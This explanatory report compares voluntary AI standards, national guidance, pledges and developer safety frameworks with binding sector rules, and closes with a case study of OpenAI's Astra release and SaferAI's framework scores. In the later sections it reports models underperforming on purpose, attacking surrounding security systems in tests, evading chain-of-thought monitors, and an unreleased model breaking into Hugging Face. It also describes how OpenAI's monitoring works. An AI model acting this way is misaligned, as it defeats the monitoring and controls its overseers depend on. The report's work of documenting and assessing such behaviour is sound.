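# Voluntary AI standards and company safety frameworks compared with enforceable rules for particular domains

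## How standards, safety frameworks and enforceable rules differ

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) face several kinds of written requirements. Some are laws. For example, a bank that uses a model to decide who gets a loan must obey lending law, and a firm that sells diagnostic software must satisfy medical device regulators. Others have no legal force of their own: technical standards, government guidance, pledges that companies sign at summits, and safety policies that developers write for themselves.

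Much more law applies to particular uses of AI than to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A developer may sell the same frontier model for writing software, summarising medical records and drafting contracts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that most initiatives to manage the risks of general-purpose AI remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

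A voluntary text and a law can have exactly the same content. Trade lawyers have long had to tell them apart, because countries can use product requirements to keep imports out. Course material from the Jean Monnet Program distinguishes them by compliance, which is voluntary for a standard and mandatory for a "technical regulation." A country can bar a product that fails a technical regulation from its market, but one that departs from a standard may still be sold, and its maker's main worry is that buyers will prefer something else.

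### Five kinds of text

A voluntary standard is a published specification of good practice that no one is legally required to follow unless a law or contract makes it binding. Committees draft and approve these specifications at standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines a standard as a technical specification from a recognised body, for repeated or continuous use, "with which compliance is not compulsory".

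For example, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out what an organisation must do to establish, run and keep improving a management system for AI (ISO/IEC, 2023). As a management-system standard, it covers how an organisation runs a process, such as managing risk, not how well a product performs. Its requirements matter only to an organisation that wants to claim it meets them or has a customer who insists that it does.

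National guidance resembles a standard in content, but a government agency writes it. In the United States, Congress directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to produce a framework for managing AI risks, which NIST released for voluntary use. More than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, and a revised version is in progress. The framework divides risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Organisations can adapt these to their own setting, resources and tolerance for risk, so two companies can both follow the guidance and accept different levels of risk.

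A pledge is a public promise by named companies, usually to a government. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced a pledge by sixteen organisations, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The signatories promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

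A safety framework is a developer's published policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards they need. NIST's document is not one of these, despite having "framework" in its name. Most safety frameworks rely on what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to add stronger safeguards or stop if a model reaches a defined level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI requires safeguards and security controls for any model rated "High", which means it could amplify existing routes to severe harm. If a model could open new routes, it is rated "Critical", and OpenAI undertakes to halt further development until its protections meet a higher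 standard.

A domain-specific rule is a legally binding requirement for one field of activity, and it applies to AI used there. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which dates from the 1970s, entitles rejected credit applicants to the lender's specific reasons. Although Congress did not have machine learning in mind, a lender that uses a model owes applicants the same explanation as one that uses a loan officer, and saying that the computer scored them too low is not enough. Older laws like this one make up much of what regulators can use. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a White House fact sheet from July 2023, points to agencies using their existing enforcement powers against unlawful bias and discrimination.

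### Five questions to ask of any text

To understand what a document does, it helps to ask who writes it, whom it binds, what it regulates, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. Its name is a poor guide. The table gives typical answers, but individual documents differ from them.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What it regulates | Who checks | What follows a breach |
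|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standard | Committees of a standards body | No one, unless a law or contract requires it | Often an organisation's processes; sometimes a product | An outside auditor, if the organisation hires one | Loss of a certificate or a customer |
| National guidance | A government agency, after consultation | No one, unless a law or contract requires it | An organisation's processes | The organisation itself | Usually nothing |
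| Pledge | Governments and companies | The signatories, but seldom in law | An organisation and its models | Mostly the signatories | Criticism and lost trust |
| Safety framework | The developer | The developer, largely by its own choice | A model | Mostly the developer | Criticism; in a few places, legal trouble |
| Domain-specific rule | A legislature or regulator | Those active in the field | A use | A regulator or a court | Fines, lawsuits, loss of permission to sell or operate |

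Whoever writes a rule or framework usually decides how much risk is acceptable. A public authority decides this in lending and aviation, while the developer decides it under a safety framework. The Seoul signatories agreed to take input on their thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but the company still makes the final decision. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model. They also note that safety frameworks typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

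Voluntary commitments and laws often apply to different companies. If a bank rents a frontier model to assess loan applications, the safety framework applies to the developer that trained the model, and lending law applies to the bank. The framework probably offers little to a rejected applicant, and lending law has little to do with whether the same model could help someone build a weapon. Pledges cover only the companies that choose to sign them. The British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

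Standards, safety frameworks and enforceable rules can apply to an organisation, a model or a use, and meeting requirements at one level does not guarantee meeting them at another. An auditor can find a company's AI management system in good order without measuring what any particular model can do. A model can pass every dangerous-capability test and still discriminate when an employer uses it to sort job applications. Safety frameworks mostly deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and models acting autonomously. According to Bengio and colleagues, they give less emphasis to some well-known harms, including unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without the subject's consent. A domain-specific rule can regulate one activity in detail but does not apply outside it.

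The voluntary texts are weakest on checking compliance. Conformity assessment is the general term for a check, by a maker or an outside body, that a product or organisation meets stated requirements. Safety frameworks have hardly any procedure for this. Bengio and colleagues report few external assessments of whether developers comply with their own frameworks. They attribute this partly to the frameworks being new, and partly to scarce public information and a lack of standardised outside audits. Signatories to the Seoul commitments agree to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models, so a company could answer that they take no part. Signatories may withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial details, but they should still share it with trusted actors such as their governments.

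White reports in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations* that the OECD economist Luis Aranda, speaking at a 2026 summit on AI standards, praised published standards for describing good practice but added that "they don't tell you how to measure good". An auditor can confirm that a company has a testing procedure, but whether the tests detect danger is a scientific question that often remains open.

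The Seoul text sets no penalty for breaches and names no enforcer. Under it, companies' approaches "may evolve", provided they publish updates with their reasons. A developer that loosens its framework and explains why has arguably kept its commitment, whereas a lender cannot change its obligations under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act by publishing its reasons.

### Between voluntary and binding

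"Voluntary" and "binding" are better thought of as the ends of a scale than as two separate categories, because a text can come to have legal consequences without any change to its wording.

European product law deliberately gives voluntary standards legal effect. Legislators set general requirements, and the European Commission asks a European standards body to write a standard that fills in the technical detail. Once a reference to the finished standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. Authorities then presume that a maker who follows it meets the matching legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise, which is called the presumption of conformity. Makers can prove compliance another way, but this may be difficult in practice. White reports that some EU organisations say they cannot effectively comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI,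 without the standards they were promised.

Safety frameworks are now subject to some legal requirements too. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, sets transparency requirements for the frameworks and for incident reporting. A duty to be open about a safety policy is much weaker than a duty to meet a safety level set by the state, so the label "binding" needs as much scrutiny as "voluntary". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and more than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025, but it is meant to help them comply with mandatory obligations in the AI Act.

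A company can also be held to its public promises under ordinary law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and a false statement about safety practices may count as deception. General law can also apply to conduct that no AI-specific text mentions. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026) that OpenAI faces a class action over a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. The plaintiffs rely on a California computer-fraud statute and argue that the autonomous nature of the incident is not a defence. No court has yet decided whether they are right.

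### How the patchwork grew

The earliest texts were statements of principle. Google published a set in 2018, the governments of the OECD agreed on theirs in 2019, and the White House issued its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022. More specific promises came in July 2023, when seven companies told the White House that they would test models before release, protect the files that contain them and help users recognise AI-generated content. The companies presented these promises as temporary. The list in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* was to hold "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) repeated the clause that September. Companies made further commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024, the EU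 published its Code of Practice in 2025, and South Korea and California passed their own laws. The US federal government kept to voluntary arrangements. According to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework for dealing with developers of "covered frontier models". On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. State legislatures meanwhile focused on narrower subjects, such as chatbots and automated decisions. The accord's signatories still described regulation as a later step. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber,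 Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord's line that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

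## Voluntary standards and national guidance

The pledges from Washington and Seoul cover few companies, most of them developers of frontier models. A hospital, an insurer or a small software firm that wants to use AI responsibly is more likely to turn to a general document such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or ISO/IEC 42001.

### The NIST framework's four functions

Organisations apply the framework through its Core, a list of 72 outcomes under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. Each outcome in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) is a statement that should become true of the organisation, such as "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems". A companion Playbook suggests actions and records for each outcome, and NIST tells users to borrow as many or as few of these suggestions as suit their business. Organisations can work through the outcomes in any order, though NIST expects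 most to set up governance first and then start mapping.

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft the letters that patients take home when they are discharged.

Govern applies to the whole hospital, not only to this system. The hospital would write an AI policy, name the people responsible for each task, train staff and decide how much risk it will tolerate. NIST's *Govern*, the Playbook chapter on this function, also suggests an inventory of AI systems, an incident response plan and a common scale for rating risks. A typical score multiplies the impact of a harm by its likelihood. If the hospital rated both from 1 to 5, a letter that leaves out a drug allergy might get 5 for impact and 2 for likelihood, for a score of 10. A clumsy sentence might get 1 for impact and 5 for likelihood, for a score of 5, so the missing allergy would rank higher even though it happens less often.

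Map produces a description of the system in the setting where people will use it. The hospital would record the letters' purpose, the expected users, the laws that apply, the model's known limits and who checks a draft before a patient sees it. It would also list any parts that come from other companies, and estimate how likely and how large the benefits and harms are. Managers should then know enough to make a first "go/no-go" decision, and may well find that an ordinary template is enough.

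Measure produces test results. Staff choose metrics for the most significant risks first, document the test data and tools, and try the system in conditions close to real use. The things to evaluate include reliability, safety, security, privacy, bias and environmental impact. People who did not build the system should take part in regular assessments. The hospital should also write down the risks it cannot or will not measure, and there could be many of these with a language model.

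Under Manage, the hospital uses the results to decide whether to go ahead, rank the risks and choose whether to reduce each one, pass it to someone else (an insurer, for example), avoid it or accept it. NIST's *Manage* recommends recording the remaining risks and telling the people who will use the system about them. The hospital also needs a plan for monitoring the letters after launch, a way to switch the system off, and a procedure for informing people when errors affect them.

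A hospital that did all this would know far more about its letters than one that only bought a licence. But the Core sets no maximum error rate for the letters. Its closest outcome is that a system "is demonstrated to be safe" before deployment and that its remaining risk does not exceed the organisation's tolerance, which the hospital chose itself under the Govern function. NIST does not inspect or certify users, so there is no register of them to count, although it does collect examples of organisations that use the framework.

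NIST released a supplement to the framework on generative AI in July 2024, and a concept note for another, aimed at operators of critical infrastructure, in April 2026. A government agency's guidance can also change when the government does. According to the web edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House used its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to tell the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The 2023 Core has a category on workforce diversity. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", now the agency's term for AI in general, as in the title of its topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017). The graphic that accompanies the draft shows the same four functions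 as before.

### ISO/IEC 42001, from scope to certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 covers many of the same topics as NIST's guidance. The main practical difference is that an organisation can hire an outside body to certify that it meets the ISO standard, so the standard sets requirements ("the organization shall") where NIST makes suggestions. The requirements that auditors check are in clauses 4 to 10, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained*.

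An organisation first decides what its management system will cover, which can be the whole company or a few products. For example, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced an accredited certificate in November 2024 for four named services, including Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, and the speech-to-text service Amazon Transcribe. The certificate provides no assurance about other AWS services.

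Top management then adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. Under clause 6, the organisation sets criteria for which risks are acceptable, assesses its AI systems against them and decides what to do about each risk. It must also carry out an impact assessment of a system's consequences for individuals, groups and society. Davies's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* explains that this assessment must cover foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use.

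Controls are measures meant to keep a risk in check. ISO/IEC list 38 in an annex to the standard, including keeping event logs, tracing where data came from and giving staff a way to report concerns. An organisation does not have to use all 38, and it can add its own. It writes a "statement of applicability", in which it lists the controls it needs and gives its reasons for including or leaving out each one. According to a note to the definition of a control, controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect", so a control can be in place and not work.

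The organisation must then monitor the system, run internal audits and hold management reviews. When it finds that it has failed to meet a requirement, it must deal with the cause. Davies notes that the organisation can decide what to monitor and measure, and calls the standard "light on detail". That suits companies that already have their own framework, but is less helpful to those that hoped to be told what to do.

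Certification follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for auditing management systems. In the first stage, auditors review the documents and judge whether the organisation is ready. In the second, they interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier carries out a lighter surveillance audit at least once a year and repeats the full audit before renewal. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings.

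The organisation pays its certifier, so certifiers need oversight too, which national accreditation bodies provide. UKAS has accredited BSI in the United Kingdom, COFRAC has accredited Bureau Veritas in France, and Norway's accreditation body has accredited DNV. In the United States, ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* lists the rules for firms that want to certify against the standard. Firms without accreditation can also sell certificates, and Davies advises companies to make sure that theirs comes from a body registered with the national accreditor.

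The first certificates for AI management systems, including AWS's, were issued before there were rules specific to AI auditors. In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for the bodies that certify these systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes a new certification market in which auditors need specific competence criteria. ANAB now includes the standard among its requirements.

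### What a certificate shows

An accredited certificate is evidence that an organisation had a working management system for the products the certificate covers when the auditors visited. Someone was responsible for risks, and the organisation had assessed the effects on people and kept records to prove it. This is somewhat useful to a customer choosing a supplier, because a company with none of these would probably be slow to notice when its product was causing harm.

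The certificate does not show how often a model gives wrong answers, whether it treats groups of people equally or how easily a user can get it to help with a crime. ISO/IEC count the results of AI systems as part of "performance", so auditors may look at test results, but they compare them with the organisation's own objectives and risk criteria. Two companies might each have a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice in 5% of conversations. If one ignores its own limit of 1%, while the other has set a limit of 10%, recorded its reasons and reviews the figure every month, the second is much more likely to keep its certificate, although the chatbots are equally dangerous. An auditor might object to a limit that lax, particularly if it broke a law, but the standard contains no numerical limit to cite.

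A developer can also replace a model several times between annual audits. The management system should cover those changes, but the auditors will see only a sample of them.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable total of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a commercial firm's summary of a worldwide count, covers 16 management standards but not ISO/IEC 42001. It lists 1,474,118 certificates for quality management (ISO 9001) and 96,709 for information security (ISO/IEC 27001). There is better evidence on why organisations use standards in general. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* summarises a 2025 survey by IFAN, an international federation of standards users, which received 861 responses. Quality and safety were the main reasons for adopting standards, and regulatory compliance and customer demands also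 kept them in daily use. Most respondents were small or medium-sized firms or European organisations, and the survey was not about AI, so it is only a rough guide to why organisations might adopt ISO/IEC 42001.

The standard has spread faster among standards bodies. CEN approved it unchanged as a European standard in March 2026, and the national standards bodies of 34 countries had to adopt it by September. This requirement does not apply to companies, and European adoption does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

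### Why AI has mostly process standards

A performance standard, unlike a process standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, sets a result that a product must achieve, regardless of how the manufacturer manages its work. To test a motorcycle helmet, for example, a laboratory puts a dummy head inside, drops the helmet onto an anvil and measures the shock that reaches the head. The helmet fails if the shock exceeds a set limit.

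Some AI standards describe how to measure performance but do not set a minimum score. For example, ISO/IEC TS 4213 describes how to assess the performance of machine-learning classifiers, which are systems that sort things into categories. Two companies that use it can compare their error rates, but it does not specify what error rate is acceptable.

Voluntary standards and guidance contain few pass marks, partly because general-purpose models have many uses. An error rate that is tolerable in film recommendations would be unacceptable in prescriptions. NIST intended its framework to be "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic", so it can hardly set one limit that suits every use. Limits are much easier to set for narrow products.

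Another reason is that the tests are often immature, and a standards committee cannot sensibly set a limit on something researchers do not yet know how to measure. The NIST Core includes a provision for risks that are hard to assess with current techniques or that have no metrics yet. Nearly four years after publishing the Core, NIST was still working on basic methods. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a notice from 24 November, requests comments on a draft about measuring uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what people could do without it.

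Process standards are also easier to agree on and quicker to produce. Committee members from dozens of countries can agree that an organisation should assess bias without agreeing on how much bias is acceptable. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause structure as the standards for quality and information security, so companies can extend a system they already run and certifiers can offer one more service.

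This is a real weakness, but process standards still have some use for a technology that changes this fast. A duty to keep testing stays useful longer than a fixed test, and a fixed test written for language models in 2023 would be nearly useless now. Buyers and governments go wrong when they treat evidence of good procedure as evidence of a safe model.

### Guidance in four countries

Britain, Australia, Singapore and Japan have relied mainly on general advice about AI rather than firm requirements. Regulators in these countries cannot fine a company simply for departing from the general AI guidance, but existing laws on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination still apply.

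**United Kingdom.** Britain's guidance is for regulators more than for companies. A March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision. The government asked existing regulators to apply these in their own fields, using the powers they already had. Ministers considered legally requiring regulators to take account of the principles but chose not to at first. Parliament had not passed a general AI law by late 2026.

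Enforcement therefore depends on which regulator covers the activity and what powers that regulator has in law. The Information Commissioner's Office can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for serious breaches of data protection law. It could fine a company whose AI system misused personal data, but it could not fine one for falling short of the white paper's idea of fairness unless the same conduct also broke data protection law. The principles have little effect on activities that no regulator supervises closely.

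**Australia.** In September 2024 the Australian government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten "guardrails", covering matters such as risk management, testing, human oversight and record-keeping. On the same day it proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, but it later backed away from binding rules. The two lists were almost identical except for the tenth item. Organisations were to engage with the people their systems affect under the voluntary version, but would have had to undergo conformity assessment to show that they complied under the mandatory one.

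In October 2025 the government's National AI Centre replaced the voluntary standard with the shorter *Guidance for AI Adoption*, built around six practices. The National AI Plan, released in December 2025, left out the stand-alone mandatory guardrails. The government chose to rely on existing laws and regulators, with a new AI Safety Institute to test systems and give advice. Nobody enforces the six practices, but the competition and consumer regulator can take a company to court for misleading customers about an AI product, and the privacy regulator can act on misuse of personal information.

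**Singapore.** The government has been publishing AI guidance for longer than the other three and has revised it as the technology changed. Its first Model AI Governance Framework, from 2019, covers internal governance, human involvement in decisions, operations and communication with users. The government added a separate framework for generative AI in 2024 and one in January 2026 for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The agent framework's advice includes limiting what an agent can access and keeping a human accountable for it.

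Singapore has also put more effort than most into testing. AI Verify, a government-backed toolkit, combines technical tests of a system with questions about the company's processes. It sets no ethical threshold and does not guarantee that a system is free of risk or bias. Singapore has adopted the international rules for AI certifiers as a national standard, Singapore Standards' *SS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). All three model frameworks remain voluntary. The Personal Data Protection Commission can fine companies, but only for breaking the data protection act.

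**Japan.** Japan is the only one of the four with a general AI statute, though the law mostly promotes the technology. Japan's parliament passed it in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The law created an AI headquarters led by the prime minister and required the government to draw up a national plan. Businesses have a duty to cooperate with government measures, but the act contains no fines for those that do not. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and respond with guidance and advice.

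The *AI Guidelines for Business*, which two ministries issued in April 2024 and have since updated, contain more detailed advice, with separate parts for developers, companies that provide AI services and companies that use them. They are not binding either. Officials might question a Japanese company that ignores them, and many firms would take such questions seriously, but any penalty would have to come from another law, such as the one on personal information.

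## Developers' own safety frameworks

Developers of frontier models use their own safety frameworks to deal with dangerous capabilities, which an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not have to measure. The developers mostly follow the same steps: they choose which risks to cover, set capability thresholds, test each model, match safeguards to the results, decide whether to release the model, and revise the framework.

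### From a list of risks to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a capability closely if it could plausibly lead to such a harm and tests can measure it. The harm must also have been impossible with the tools of 2021, and be either immediate or irreversible. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met these conditions. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological weapons, which did not, in a lower tier for further study. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the framework applies only to dangers that someone has already named and can measure.

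Other developers list different risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems with goals their developers did not intend, and the automation of research. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind has the broadest coverage of twelve developers and is the only one to cover all four of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research. Cohere, a smaller developer, leaves out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considers the research on them immature.

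The developer then defines how much ability is too much. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. A model is "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or could carry out the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment.

Thresholds that sound alike can differ considerably between companies. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes from AI doing the research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. A year at double speed would bring two years' gains, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). OpenAI's speed test for Critical self-improvement is progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several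 months. The baselines are not identical, but a tripling of speed could easily meet Anthropic's threshold and not OpenAI's.

Testing is difficult because a low score may only mean that the testers failed to draw out the model's full abilities. OpenAI uses automated tests that it can repeat often, and periodically checks them with deeper studies. If a model seems to be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI may assume the highest level of ability that the evidence allows. In its log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its early evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In February 2026 it added that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research now required judgments "more subjective than we would like".

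For a model it rates High, OpenAI requires strong security during development and, if the danger is misuse, protections against misuse before release. The halt it promises at the Critical level lasts until it has specified stronger safeguards. For each threshold, Anthropic lists the safeguards it plans to use itself and those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Its planned safeguards against chemical and biological weapons include filters that block dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model.

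Senior staff decide whether to release a model. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends whether to deploy it. Executives can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has an oversight role at the company. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google makes an AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council responsible for managing risks from its models.

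Finally, the developer can change the policy. Anthropic's board must approve changes, and the company publishes each new version with a list of differences. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, was the ninth since September 2023. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had missed a three-month deadline for one round of evaluations by three days. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. The breach was trivial, and Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily.

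### OpenAI's decision on Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first time it had given any model a Critical rating. A model crosses this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out that its Astra model had such capabilities after several days of internal tests. Because of this uncertainty, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its test environments, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent and paused any work on the model that did not yet meet the new security requirements. It also told the US government, though Axios' *OpenAI slows release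 of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official describing this as voluntary.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) estimates that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. If the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Many Astra training and evaluation jobs were still on hold at the time of publication.

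By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to confirm the rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether it can turn known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

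OpenAI then had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough. In tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve got past this layer of protection, though OpenAI has others, including filters and account monitoring. In a second set of tests, the models could attack surrounding security systems instead of doing a very hard assigned task. Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

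OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first announcement. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted this would also block some legitimate defensive work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors inspect, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable, partly because Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules in ordinary tests.

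The framework clearly had some effect, since OpenAI delayed a flagship product and published unflattering facts. It is less clear whether OpenAI "halted" development. It paused the Astra work that fell short of its new controls and let the rest continue. This probably complies with the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards and lets OpenAI decide when it has done so. The Michael Dukakis Institute, which wants a public registry of models that cross such thresholds, credited OpenAI for its openness but pointed out that the company had both written the scale and applied it. OpenAI promised to involve government agencies and selected safety organisations in testing, but nobody outside the company had to approve the release.

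The threshold also did not prevent the most serious incident of that summer, when a different unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing the model. OpenAI had not rated that model Critical. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks because of the break-in, not because a test result had reached a threshold.

### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

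Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, scored twelve company safety frameworks against 65 criteria. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 50% for moderate detail with important gaps, and 100% for exemplary treatment. The criteria fall into four areas that count equally towards the total, though some criteria carry more weight than others within each area. Anthropic's framework, for example, scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in the four areas, for a total of about 34%.

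| Developer | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
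| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The scores measure written commitments, not how safe a company's models are. A developer with careful engineers still scores badly if its document is vague, and a detailed document scores well even if the developer ignores it. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without an evaluation report, although it had promised in its framework to share the results. The scores also don't measure the quality of the commitments. A company can earn points for defining a threshold even if it has set the threshold too high to catch anything.

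SaferAI's scores also involve a good deal of judgment. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more checked it for consistency. SaferAI published more than 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions so that others could disagree. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. AI Lab Watch also counts things outside the framework, such as safety research, while SaferAI rewards Meta for describing specific ways in which a catastrophe could happen. SaferAI also has some stake in the results. It helped G42, which came third, write its framework, and it took its criteria from a 2025 proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the study.

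The median score of 18% is measured against criteria that Stelling and colleagues based on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. They describe the criteria as an aspirational benchmark and accept that low scores may be natural in a field this young. Falling short of 54% is harder to excuse, because a company could reach that score by copying the best written commitment that any of the twelve has already made on each criterion.

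### Where the commitments are weak

The frameworks' wording often leaves important decisions open. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major steps, including a pause in development, and it was often unclear who could veto a decision. They marked Google DeepMind down for relying on such language. Developers have a reason to avoid firm promises about technology they do not yet understand, but vague commitments make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has broken them.

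Many thresholds also lack measurable conditions. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and several used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying what would count. In the Astra decision, OpenAI's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the test sets no figure to compare with a refusal rate of 91.5%. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post on the blog ailabwatch, described the new version as clearer than the old one but found almost nothing on how sure OpenAI had to be that safeguards worked, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

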